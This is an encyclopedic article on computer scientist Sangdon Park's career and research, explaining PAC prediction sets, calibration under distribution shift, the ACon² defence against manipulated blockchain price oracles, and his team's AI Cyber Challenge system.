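# Sangdon Park: career and research from the University of Pennsylvania to POSTECH

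## Who is Sangdon Park, and how did he come to POSTECH?

Sangdon Park (박상돈) is a computer scientist who works on statistical guarantees that limit how often a machine-learned model gives a wrong answer, at a rate an engineer can set in advance. He is an assistant professor in the Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and the computer science department at POSTECH, a university of science and technology in Pohang, South Korea. He studied in Seoul, earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021 and spent nearly two years at Georgia Tech in Atlanta before joining POSTECH in August 2023. These dates come from his July 2025 CV, and his home page listed him in the same post in June 2026.

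Another Korean researcher who publishes under the name Sangdon Park works on edge computing, pricing and game theory (Park, 2026). The 1,213 citations he reported for 38 works in February 2026 do not include citations of the POSTECH researcher's work.

### Seoul and Philadelphia

Park earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from Seoul National University in 2010, after a two-year break for military service. From 2008 he worked as an undergraduate researcher in the university's Biointelligence Laboratory, and he wrote his bachelor's thesis, on the behaviour of crowds of avatars in virtual worlds, under Byoung-Tak Zhang. He moved to computer vision for his master's degree in electrical and computer engineering. His adviser was Kyoung Mu Lee, whom the reporter 김 (2026), in *국내 석학 이경무 교수, AI 시대 연구자 경쟁력은 '논문 수' 아닌 '질문'*, calls an authority in that field. Park's 2012 master's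 thesis is about detecting abnormal objects in images, meaning objects that do not fit the scene around them. It won a dissertation award from the university, and Park presented related work with Lee at the European Conference on Computer Vision the same year. He later worked on a related problem, recognising inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, in two papers with Ramneet Kaur and others, published in 2021 and 2023.

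Park held a doctoral fellowship at Pennsylvania from 2013 to 2021. One of his two advisers there, Insup Lee, directs the PRECISE Center, a research centre for embedded computing that he co-founded in 2008. According to Penn Engineering's *Insup Lee*, his main concern is the correctness, safety and security of embedded systems on which lives depend, such as those in medical devices. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems because their software controls something physical. Park's first papers at Penn were on related subjects. He and many others co-wrote a 2016 paper on teams of humans and robots. In 2017 he, James Weimer and Lee published a study of attacks on simple classifiers through tampered training data. A year later he won $4,500 in a Korean cyber-security paper competition with work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model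 gets them wrong.

Up to this point Park had worked on attack and defence, and had not begun the work on uncertainty that he is now known for. His second adviser, Osbert Bastani, joined the department in 2018, according to Penn CIS's *In the Spotlight*. Park was by then about five years into his fellowship. The first two papers that Park's CV lists with Bastani as a co-author date from 2020. Both papers, and most of what the two have written together since, deal with how far one can rely on a model's prediction. The dates suggest, but do not prove, that Bastani's arrival changed the direction of Park's doctorate.

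Bastani earned his doctorate at Stanford and also belongs to Lee's PRECISE Center. His group, trustML@Penn, works at the intersection of programming languages and machine learning, and one of its aims is to make learned systems more trustworthy using techniques from programming languages. Researchers in that field often prove that a program meets a written specification. Nobody can do that line by line for a neural network with millions of learned numbers, but it is still possible to seek a proven limit on how often the network errs, which is the goal of the joint papers. The test cases reflect Lee's side of the partnership and include suppressing false alarms from medical monitors.

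Edgar Dobriban, of the statistics department at Penn's Wharton School, sat on Park's thesis committee and became a regular co-author. Two of their joint papers extend Park's methods to settings where the data change. The 2022 paper deals with new tasks that have only a few examples to learn from, and the 2024 paper deals with changes in how often each right answer occurs. Such results rest on statistical proofs about random samples. The other committee members were Kostas Daniilidis, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University, and Nikolai Matni, who had co-written one of the 2020 papers. Park also spent the summer of 2020 as a research intern at Google Cloud AI in Sunnyvale, California, hosted by Kihyuk Sohn.

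He finished in 2021 with a thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation Toward Safe Ai*, on how to measure a model's uncertainty and prove the measurement correct. In the abstract, he notes that safety-critical systems depend on predictors "which may not be always correct". He then considers both the case where the data in use resemble the training data and the case where the inputs have changed.

### What a prediction set is

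A phone app that names a dog's breed from a photograph might label a small brown dog "toy terrier, 95%". Ordinary training does not ensure that about ninety-five of every hundred photographs with this result show toy terriers, though most people would read the number that way. Training pushes the model to give the right breed a high number on the photographs in its training data, and a model can become very good at this while its numbers on new photographs are far too high. Such an app also typically divides 100% among the breeds on its list, so it labels even a photograph of a cat as some breed of dog, sometimes with a high number.

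A prediction set gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one. Park also uses dogs to illustrate this in his spring 2026 lecture *AI Security*, where the output for one picture is "toy terrier, bulldog, poodle". A longer list means more uncertainty. The list has only one breed when the picture is easy for the model, while a list of fifteen is a reason for the owner to ask a vet.

To decide how long each list should be, the app's makers need a calibration set, such as a thousand photographs, not used in training, of dogs whose breeds they know. They run the app on all thousand and record the score it gives the true breed each time, even when another breed scores higher. Then they choose a cut-off that the true breed's score reaches in 950 of the thousand cases. From then on, the app lists every breed that reaches the cut-off, and on similar photographs the list should contain the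 right breed about 95% of the time.

The method works even if the model's percentages are unreliable. If the true breed often gets a tiny score, the cut-off will be low and the lists long. An app could meet the guarantee by always listing every breed, so Park's thesis also requires the sets to be small enough to be useful. A different thousand photographs would have given a slightly different cut-off, and the guarantees he developed at Penn allow for this. The ninety-five in a hundred is an average over many photographs, not a guarantee for any one photograph or breed.

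All of this depends on new photographs being like the thousand. Suppose the makers took theirs in parks, in summer, and an animal shelter then uses the app on dogs behind wire under a weak lamp. A dog's breed doesn't change with the setting, but the scores for the true breed may now be lower. More of them would then fall short of the old cut-off, and the list might miss the right breed twenty times in a hundred instead of the five the makers promised. The staff couldn't tell from the screen, because the lists would look the same as before.

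This difference between the calibration data and the data seen in use is called a distribution shift. The shelter's case is a milder kind, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. If we know something about how the new photographs differ from the old ones, we can restore the guarantee, and Park's thesis gives a way to do so. His proof assumes that the input distributions are smooth, which the plain version of the guarantee does not require.

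### Atlanta and Pohang

In September 2021 Park went to Georgia Tech as a postdoctoral researcher, mentored by Taesoo Kim, who works on systems security. Their joint papers from this period apply machine learning to compiled programs in the language Rust, and prediction sets to the price feeds that blockchain programs rely on. The work with Kim introduced an opponent who changes the data on purpose, whereas in the dog example the photographs change because somebody carries the phone into a shelter. Their connection has lasted. Kim co-wrote one of Park's main papers on language models in 2024, and Park belongs to Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge of the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025.

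Park gave talks in South Korea well before he moved back. He spoke at DGIST, an institute of science and technology in Daegu, in December 2021. In March 2023 he gave a talk on "uncertainty learning" at POSTECH, and in April he gave it again at KAIST and Seoul National University. His appointment at Georgia Tech ended in July, and he started at POSTECH in August.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, named Park an outstanding reviewer in 2021 and 2023. He served as an area chair for NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and for ICML, another leading conference, in 2025, overseeing the review of a batch of papers. He won a best-paper award at an ICML workshop in 2023, and in 2024 NeurIPS chose a paper from his group as a "spotlight", a distinction given to about two per cent of papers.

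### His stated aims

Park's public statements are mostly abstracts and lecture slides, and they raise a practical concern. In the abstract for his April 2023 talk in Seoul, *Uncertainty Learning for Trustworthy and Secure AI*, he observed that AI systems are now used in safety-critical settings because they perform so well, and that "careless deployment raises concerns". His answer was the prediction set, with a guarantee that should hold under both covariate shift and "Byzantine adversaries", participants in a system who may send any false data.

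A year later, in a seminar for his new colleagues, he turned to systems with several AI parts. Park (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, warned that "a small untrustworthy AI component leads to catastrophic consequences" for the large system around it. "Catastrophic" here refers to the failure of a product or a network because of one bad part. One of his examples was a chatbot that searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. If the search fails in up to 5% of cases and the writing in up to another 5%, the whole system can fail in up to 10%, so the engineer has to allow for both.

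He develops the same view in Trustworthy ML, a graduate course he taught in autumn 2023, autumn 2024 and spring 2025. In the opening lecture, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Park gives reasons to distrust models: they invent facts, write insecure code, leak private data, reproduce gender and cultural bias, and copy artists' work. (On invented facts, he adds a slide with the words "Getting Better!") He then borrows three principles from modern cryptography, replacing the textbook's "security" with "trust". A researcher should formally define trust, state the assumptions precisely, and prove that the method meets the definition.

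Park's course timetable emphasizes learning theory and prediction sets. *Trustworthy ML (2025 Spring)* (Park, 2025) lists six sessions on learning theory and five on prediction sets and related methods, compared with three each on adversarial attacks, privacy and "unlearning" (removing particular examples from a trained model), and one on fairness. The reading list in the official syllabus, POSTECH's *2025년도 1학기 신뢰할 수 있는 기계학습 (CSED618-01) 강의계획서* (2025), is similarly theoretical. It includes a tutorial on conformal prediction, the family of methods to which prediction sets belong, and textbooks on learning theory, privacy and fairness. In spring 2026, Park added an undergraduate course on how to attack AI systems. He explains in POSTECH's *2026년도 1학기 특강* (2026) that he did so because safety and security concerns are growing as AI becomes practical.

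Park's name for his field has changed over these years. In 2023 he was designing "safe and secure" AI systems, and in 2024 "trustworthy" ones. By July 2025 he listed "AI Alignment" among his research interests, and it was still on his home page in June 2026. In the AI security lecture, he defines alignment as fitting AI to human "values", such as correctness, secure code, fairness and safety. Many writers on AI safety use the word more narrowly, to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intended. By Park's definition, misidentifying a dog's breed is already a small failure of alignment, and a prediction set is a tool for alignment. He reviews the usual remedies, training on human feedback and filters around the model, and calls a "Theoretical Guarantee" their "Missing Piece".

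Park also used this vocabulary at a diplomatic meeting, the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. He spoke in a breakout session on 9 September under the title "Trustworthy Military-AI: AI Controllability". The Korea Times (2024) describes REAIM as a global forum on rules for military AI. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, the second after one in The Hague in 2023. It closed with a declaration, the "Blueprint for Action", which 61 states supported, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Park's course, the sessions on prediction sets come under the heading "controllable", which there means that the user picks an error rate and the method keeps to it. Delegates at such a summit may well take the word to mean a commander's power to stop or overrule a machine, and the title of his talk doesn't make clear which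 meaning he intended.

There are no known interviews with Park in Korean or English, and no known statements by him on AI regulation or catastrophic risk to society.

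## What did he develop during his doctorate at Pennsylvania?

Park's main doctoral result was a procedure for setting the cut-off of a prediction set so that a proven limit on its error rate holds. He and his co-authors then adapted the procedure to inputs that have changed since calibration. He also worked on the related problems of tampered training data and unreliable scores.

*Resilient Linear Classification* (2017), which he wrote with Weimer and Lee, studies a simple classifier that separates two groups of examples with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. An attacker who alters enough training examples can move the line. Park, Weimer and Lee added a majority constraint, which lets the training algorithm choose only a line that puts at least half the positive examples and at least half the negative ones on the correct side. This protection ends when the attacker controls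 half of either group. According to the abstract in the University of Pennsylvania's repository, they proved that this classifier is strictly more resilient to worst-case tampering than the traditional ones, and it also held up better on medical data about irregular heartbeats.

The second problem was calibration, or making a model's percentages match how often it is right. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) tried to calibrate models after a covariate shift, using labelled examples from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new. They trained a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, and gave more weight to the old examples that resembled the new. They also transformed the inputs to make the two settings look more alike.

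In one test, a classifier trained on one collection of handwritten digits had to read digits from another. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 42 percentage points on average. Ordinary calibration on the original digits reduced the gap to 37 points, and the new method reduced it to 11. With pictures of office objects, ordinary calibration could widen the gap. When a classifier trained on camera photographs was tested on images from Amazon, ordinary calibration increased the gap from 35 points to 66, while the new method reduced it to 21. A score that is off by 21 points on average is still of little use to an engineer. Prediction sets avoid this problem because their guarantee doesn't require accurate scores.

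### Setting the cut-off

*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure that the later papers build on. ("Confidence set" here means a prediction set.) The procedure starts with temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models. The engineer raises all the model's probabilities to the same power and rescales them so they add up to one again. If the power is one half, 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The power is the only number to fit, so a fairly small set of labelled examples is enough.

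Temperature scaling never changes the order of the breeds for a single photograph. It can change how a breed on one photograph ranks against a breed on another, and this affects the lists because one cut-off applies to all photographs. The prediction set for a photograph x is

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ τ }

where f is the score function, y is a possible breed and τ is the cut-off. A lower τ means longer lists and fewer misses. Let L(C) be the true error rate, the share of all future photographs whose breed is missing from the list. The PAC guarantee is then

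P[ L(C) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability refers to the random draw of the calibration set. The engineer chooses both numbers. ε is the error rate they can tolerate ("approximately correct"), and δ is the risk they accept that an unlucky calibration set leads to a higher one ("probably").

It remains to decide how many misses on the calibration set are acceptable. If a cut-off had a true error rate of exactly ε, the chance of seeing k or fewer misses among n examples would be the lower tail of the binomial distribution:

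Σ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

The procedure takes the largest k for which this chance is below δ. It then sets τ as high as possible while allowing at most k misses.

Suppose the makers of the dog app have 100 calibration photographs and choose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With a true error rate of 10%, they would expect ten misses. The chance of four or fewer is 0.024, and the chance of five or fewer is 0.058, which is above δ, so they can allow at most four. They sort the 100 scores of the true breeds from low to high and put the cut-off at the fifth lowest. If they had allowed ten misses, the true error rate would have exceeded 10% in about 58% of such attempts. With 1,000 photographs they could allow about 84 misses, which is closer to 10%.

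### The first experiments

Park and colleagues tested the procedure on three main tasks, with ε at 1% and δ at one in 100,000. The first was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, with 20,000 images used for calibration. A general-purpose bound from learning theory requires a safety margin of about 3.5 percentage points, which exceeds the 1% allowance, so it yields no valid cut-off. The binomial tail bound does yield one, allowing roughly 140 misses among the calibration images.

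ResNet's top prediction is wrong on 21% of the images, and its sets were much larger for those images, as one would hope. Two older networks, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, have top predictions that are wrong on 29% and 48% of images, and their sets were larger than ResNet's. Those sets missed the true label on 0.61% and 0.66% of test images, within the limit. Temperature scaling was less dependable, since it shrank AlexNet's sets but enlarged GoogLeNet's.

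The second task was to track an object through a video, using 99 video sequences. The network predicts an average and a variance for the position of each side of a rectangle around the object, and the prediction set is a region of possible rectangles. Each example is a pair of neighbouring frames. The proof requires independent examples, but pairs from the same video resemble one another, so the guarantee does not strictly cover this case.

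The third was the "half-cheetah", a simulated running robot. A learned model predicts its movements over the next 20 time steps, and the set has to contain the whole path. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors build up. Park and his co-authors accounted for this by adding up the variances of the earlier steps, which made the sets somewhat smaller when 5,000 simulated runs were used for calibration. Temperature scaling, with a separate power for each time step, shrank the sets more.

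The procedure can also exceed its target error rate, ε, with probability up to δ. On one of two small extra datasets, the measured error was 12.5% with ε set to 10% and δ to 5%.

### How much of this was new

The guarantee was not new. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem can, "with some work", be shown to be equivalent to one that Vladimir Vovk, a founder of conformal prediction, published in 2013. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) traced the same kind of guarantee back to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance regions.

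The usual guarantee in conformal prediction is weaker because it averages over the calibration set as well as the new example, so some calibration sets can give too many errors if others give fewer. A company that calibrates its product once and then sells it for years gets no benefit from the better calibration sets it might have drawn. The separate δ limits the probability of drawing a calibration set that gives too many errors, and Vovk's theorem already included it.

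In the 2020 paper, Park and his co-authors claim four contributions: calibrated scores suited to deep networks, an explicit link to learning theory, an efficient algorithm, and an extension to learned models of movement such as the half-cheetah's. Whether calibrated scores help is an empirical question, and for GoogLeNet they did not. The algorithm is useful but short, because it only sorts and counts. The link to learning theory has probably mattered most, because it treats the cut-off as a single number to learn from data. Park's later papers keep that framework and change the assumptions about the data.

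### An average over cases

A test on hospital alarms shows the limits of an average guarantee. It used data from 100 patients, around a year old, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Monitors there sound an alarm when a child's blood oxygen falls too low, but many alarms are false and staff grow tired of them. Park and colleagues built prediction sets from two possible answers, "true alarm" and "false alarm", with ε at 2%. Their system silenced an alarm only when the set contained just "false alarm".

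It silenced 176 of the 630 false alarms (28%) and 13 of the 187 true ones. Those 13 errors were 1.6% of all 817 alarms, so the system stayed within its limit. But they were 7% of the true alarms, which matter most.

The paper also overstates the guarantee. It states that an alarm the system silences is false with probability at least 1 − ε, here 98%, but the guarantee limits wrongly silenced alarms only as a share of all alarms, not as a share of silenced alarms. Of the 189 alarms the system silenced, 13 (6.9%) were true. Park later studied this second kind of error rate, the share of errors among silenced alarms, for language models.

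A hospital could calibrate on true alarms alone, and the same theorem would then limit the share of true alarms that the system silences, but this takes far more data. With ε at 2% and δ at one in 100,000, the hospital would need at least 570 true alarms, even if it allowed no misses. Park and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 alarms, of which only about 230 would be true if the mix was the same as in the test. A guarantee for every single input is harder still. The researchers call it "very strong, and hard to ensure in practice", but add that their approach extends readily to chosen groups of inputs.

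### When the inputs change

The 2021 paper deals with covariate shift, as in the example of the animal shelter. The app's makers have labelled photographs from the parks but only unlabelled ones from the shelter. The importance weight of a photograph is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how likely the photograph is in the parks and q(x) how likely it is at the shelter. A dim picture might have a weight of 4 and a sunny one a weight of 0.2.

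Park and colleagues use the weights for rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. For each calibration photograph, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the photograph if the number is at most w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. If b is 4, they always keep a photograph with a weight of 4, keep one with a weight of 1 a quarter of the time, and keep one with a weight of 0.2 one time in twenty. The photographs they keep have the shelter's mix of pictures and still have their labels from the parks, so the makers can apply the binomial procedure to them as before.

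The drawback is that only n/b examples remain on average, or about 25 of the 100 photographs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is too few for a useful set, because even a cut-off with no misses requires at least 29 examples (0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047). With 25, the procedure lists every breed. The makers would need 400 photographs to have about 100 left.

In practice nobody knows the true weights, so the robust version of the method needs only an interval for each one. It assumes the worst case by giving the highest possible weight to every calibration example that the set misses and the lowest to every example that it covers. Park and his coauthors prove that this choice gives the largest error bound that the intervals allow. They allocate half of δ to the risk that the intervals are wrong and half to the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

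To get the intervals, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and sort the inputs into ten bins by its output. The proportions of old and new inputs in each bin give a range for the weights in that bin.

They tested the method on nine pairs of settings, with ε at 10% and δ at one in 100,000. Seven pairs used DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They trained the model on all six styles, then tested it on either all six or just one. The other two pairs used ImageNet, one with tiny adversarial changes to the images and the other with 13 kinds of artificial corruption. The table compares the robust method with the 2020 procedure without any correction, a weighted form of conformal prediction that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, and a cautious method that divides ε by the largest weight. Each cell gives the average error rate and the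 average number of answers in a set.

| New setting | No correction | Weighted conformal | Cautious | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 9.3%, 10.7 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Sketch | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 2.0%, 141.7 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Painting | 15.9%, 15.4 | 11.3%, 30.0 | 2.5%, 125.4 | 7.6%, 52.8 |
| Quickdraw | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 2.1%, 23.8 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
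| Real | 7.9%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.2 | 3.2%, 47.8 | 6.8%, 11.8 |
| Clipart | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 0.0%, 345.0 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infograph | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 0.0%, 345.0 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 0.0%, 1,000.0 | 4.9%, 13.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 0.0%, 1,000.0 | 6.1%, 35.8 |

The procedure without correction and weighted conformal prediction each exceeded the 10% limit in five of the nine settings. Weighted conformal prediction is designed for the weaker guarantee and assumes that the weights are known. The cautious method never exceeded the limit, but it listed every answer in four settings. The robust method stayed under 8% in all nine.

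However, its sets are often too large to be very useful. On infographics it lists 216 of the 345 possible answers, because the underlying model misclassifies 71% of those images. Even without any shift, its sets are about 60% larger than those of the plain procedure. The adversarial result is also limited, because the method adapted to unlabelled images from the same attack, which a defender facing a new attack would not have.

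The proof depends on several assumptions that are hard to check in practice, including that the change is a covariate shift and that the weights have an upper limit. The second assumption requires every kind of input in the new setting to occur already in the old one. In the ImageNet tests, Park and his coauthors tried to meet this requirement by training the network to represent old and new images similarly.

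The intervals must also contain the true weights. The theory ensures this if the probabilities of old and new inputs are nearly constant within each bin, but in general the number of bins this requires grows exponentially with the number of features. The network has 2,048 features, and Park and his coauthors used ten bins. They also say there is no systematic way to choose the number that sets how far the probabilities may vary within a bin. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) later called this part of the method "a heuristic". The experiments suggest that it works well enough on these images, but a user cannot confirm that it works in a new setting without labels from that setting.

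Park and colleagues list three follow-ups from 2021 and 2022 that address the same weakness. Ying Jin and colleagues also take the worst case over a range of weights. Yachong Yang and colleagues combine estimated weights with an estimate of the prediction error, so the result depends less on the weights alone, but their guarantee is only approximate. Hongxiang Qiu, Dobriban and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen develop a parallel approach for the PAC guarantee.

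### Extensions and later use

Park continued this line of work after he left Penn. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (2022), Park, Lee and colleagues consider a model that must adapt to a new task from a few examples, such as the image classifier in a self-driving car that moves to Alaska. They add a third number, α, for the share of new tasks on which the error rate may exceed ε. In a test on small groups of ImageNet categories, 25 labelled examples per new task were enough to keep the error below 10% on at least 90% of tasks, but the method first needed 500 other tasks with 2,500 calibration examples each.

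The label-shift paper by Si and colleagues covers the case where some answers become more common while each still looks the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. Here each answer has a weight, which can be calculated from the classifier's mistakes on old data and how often it gives each answer on new data. The method carries the uncertainty in both through every step of the calculation to produce intervals with a proven guarantee. In a test on chest X-rays, one condition rose from 4.5% of cases to 44.5%, and the prediction sets stayed within their error limit, which was a generous 30%. They also stayed within their limit on all four other datasets. When the shift was small and data were scarce, the sets were no smaller than those of the cautious method.

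*Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) is another extension, which combines several guarantees. It builds prediction sets for a detector whose three parts propose regions of an image, decide whether an object is present and locate it. The error limits of the parts add up, as in Park's chatbot example, but the limit for the proposals counts twice because both later parts rely on them. In the paper's experiment, the error limit for the whole detector was 20%.

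*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) also applies the 2020 procedure to computer code. Park was not involved, though Bastani had been one of his advisers. A list of every plausible program would be too long to read, so the method uses a single program with gaps, which represents all the ways of filling them. In one example, a model writes a database query that leaves out a table it needs. The method replaces the doubtful part with two gaps, and the correct query is among the possible completions. To apply the 2020 procedure, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani had to arrange the candidate programs in a sequence so that each step to a lower cut-off only removes more code. The binomial count then sets the cut-off, as it does for dog breeds.

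## How did his postdoctoral work at Georgia Tech lead into computer security?

With Taesoo Kim, his mentor at Georgia Tech, Park began studying a case where someone makes money by falsifying the data. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) used prediction sets to protect lending programs from false prices. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference, published the paper in 2023.

### False prices on a blockchain

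A blockchain is a shared ledger, and many computers each keep an identical copy of it. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run programs called "smart contracts". Every computer has to get the same result from the same program, so a smart contract can't look up a price on the internet, because two computers might see different prices a second apart. Instead, it takes outside data from a single agreed source, called an oracle. A false price from the oracle affects every contract that relies on it.

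Park and colleagues illustrate the harm with a simplified loan. A borrower deposits ether, Ethereum's currency, and may borrow two thirds of its value in dollars. With ether at $400, a deposit of 375 ether is worth $150,000 and secures a loan of $100,000. The lending contract takes its price from an automated exchange, where the price depends on how much of each currency is in the exchange's pool. An attacker buys enough ether there to raise the exchange's price to $1,733. The same deposit now secures a loan of $433,333. The attacker takes the loan, sells the extra ether back and never repays, giving up a deposit worth only $150,000. All these steps fit into one transaction, so other traders have no chance to correct the price.

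One common defence is to average the price over time, but a long window makes the average out of date and a short one still lets an attacker move it. Another is to take the median price from several exchanges, which withstands one false price among three but doesn't show how far the exchanges disagree.

### An interval for each source, then a vote

ACon² (short for "adaptive conformal consensus") first predicts an interval for the next price at each source. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, keeps a running estimate of the price and predicts the next price as a bell curve. The height of the curve is the score function, and the interval contains every price whose score reaches a cut-off.

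Park's earlier work took the cut-off from a fixed calibration set, but this algorithm adjusts it as prices arrive. When an interval misses the actual price, the algorithm lowers the cut-off, which widens later intervals. When misses become rarer than the target, it can raise the cut-off again. This method doesn't require estimating importance weights or knowing how the new prices differ from the old. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one limits the average share of misses over a long period, so misses can still cluster at any particular moment.

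The second step is a vote. If there are K sources and an attacker can control at most β of them, the final set is

C = { y : at least K − β of the K intervals contain y }

Suppose there are three exchanges and one may be hostile, so a price is accepted only if it falls within at least two exchanges' intervals. If two honest exchanges have intervals of $396–404 and $398–406, and a manipulated one has $1,720–1,745, only prices from $398 to $404 are accepted. Park and colleagues suggest that a lender use the lowest accepted price, here $398, at which 375 ether secures a loan of $99,500. If the lender instead averaged exchange prices of $400, $402 and $1,733, it would get $845 and lend about $211,000 against the same ether.

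If an attacker controlled two exchanges and gave them different false prices, no price would get two votes and the set would be empty, which Park and colleagues interpret as "I don't know". But if both exchanges showed the same false price, the set would contain that price and the lender would see nothing unusual.

If every honest interval contains the true price, that price has at least K − β votes and stays in the set. The set can therefore miss the true price only when at least one honest interval does, so its long-run miss rate is at most the sum of the intervals' miss rates. To keep the total within 1% with three sources, each interval is allowed a miss rate of a third of 1%. There is also an error term, which shrinks as more prices arrive.

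The guarantee assumes the user knows β, or at least doesn't set it too low. Park and colleagues suggest setting it to half of K, rounded down, which allows for one hostile source out of three. With an odd number of sources, this also ensures that at least one honest source voted for every price in the set. But with two sources, a price needs only one vote, so the set would include all of a false interval.

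They also assume that an exchange's price, when nobody manipulates it, follows the same distribution as the true price. Traders bring this about by buying ether where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, but this takes time. They further assume that the sources are independent of one another once past prices are known, which is doubtful when one piece of news moves every exchange at once.

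### The price data

The first test used the dollar price of ether for every minute of 2021 from the exchanges Uniswap, Coinbase and Binance, with a target miss rate of 1%. Nobody knows the true price, so Park and colleagues used the median of the sources, which makes this partly a test of whether the sources agree. The miss rate stayed close to the target, rose slightly after an abrupt increase in the price, and then recovered. The sets were about $40 wide on average.

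The second test used a real theft. On 2 April 2022, an attacker took about $15.6 million from the lending service Inverse Finance after making a minor currency, INV, look far more valuable than it was. The attacker did this by swapping 500 ether for about 1,700 INV on the exchange SushiSwap. The table shows how many INV one ether would buy. The "time average" is the kind of price feed Inverse Finance relied on.

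| Time | SushiSwap | Uniswap | Coinbase | Median | Time average | ACon² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:03:50 | 9.37 | 9.18 | 9.14 | 9.18 | 8.85 | 8.91–9.64 |
| 11:04:00 | 0.17 | 9.18 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 8.86 | 8.91–9.45 |
| 11:04:10 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.17 | empty |
| 11:04:20 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.17 | 5.03–5.11 |

At 11:04:00 the vote excluded the false price. Ten seconds later, other traders had begun to exploit the gap, prices on the three exchanges had diverged, and the set was empty, which indicated a problem that the median did not reveal. With only SushiSwap and Uniswap as sources, the set at 11:04:00 ran from 0.10 to 9.45, which is too wide to use as a price but still useful as a warning sign.

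The last row is less reassuring because the warning disappeared after a single reading, when the intervals for SushiSwap and Uniswap happened to overlap slightly. The resulting set is very narrow, which normally indicates confidence, yet it contains none of the three exchange prices. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a common price may fail in such a period, but argue that manipulation is too rare to affect the long-run miss rate much. However, a lender loses its money in those rare moments. It would have to stop lending for some time after an empty set, and the theorem doesn't determine how long.

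Cost is another obstacle, because Ethereum charges for computation in units of "gas". An ordinary trade used about 113,000 units, and a trade that also updated the exchange's interval used about 726,000, more than six times as much.

Park's other main project with Kim in these years was closer to traditional security research. In *Unsafe's Betrayal* (2022), Park, X. Cheng and Kim applied machine learning to reverse engineering, which means finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. They studied programs written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors except in sections that the programmer marks as "unsafe".

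### The AI Cyber Challenge

Park had moved to POSTECH by the time Kim's Team Atlanta competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The team's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, POSTECH and KAIST, another South Korean university. Entrants had to build a system that finds and repairs security flaws in other people's software without human help.

*SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final. In the final, the systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on open-source programs in C and Java. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so that they could not already be in the language models' training data. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

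A system earned one or two points for an input that triggers a flaw, usually by crashing the program, and three to six for a patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working. It could earn more by judging warnings from other tools and by linking related findings correctly. The penalty for errors was mild at first but grew with the share of wrong submissions. A system with half its submissions wrong on a project lost about 6% of its points there, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%.

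Team Atlanta won with 392.76 points, well ahead of the security companies Trail of Bits (219.35) and Theori (210.68), according to *ATLANTIS*, the technical report on the winning system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The system found 43 of 70 flaws and repaired 31 correctly. No other team found more than 41 or repaired more than 20. (Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in the scored projects.) ATLANTIS also cost the most to run, at $103,300 against $39,600 for the runner-up.

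Georgia Tech (2025) quotes Kim as saying that the team began as "AI skeptics", and reports that the prize was $4 million. Team Atlanta gave half the money to SSLab, a research group at Georgia Tech, partly to keep running ATLANTIS on open-source software.

### How ATLANTIS works

ATLANTIS consists of several systems that share as little as possible, so that a fault in one does not stop the others. Three of them look for flaws, one in C programs, one in Java programs and one in both. They rely heavily on fuzzing, an older technique in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Language models help by writing inputs in the format the program expects, or by reading the code and constructing an input to trigger a suspected flaw. The system for both languages produced 84 of the 118 inputs that passed the contest's first check.

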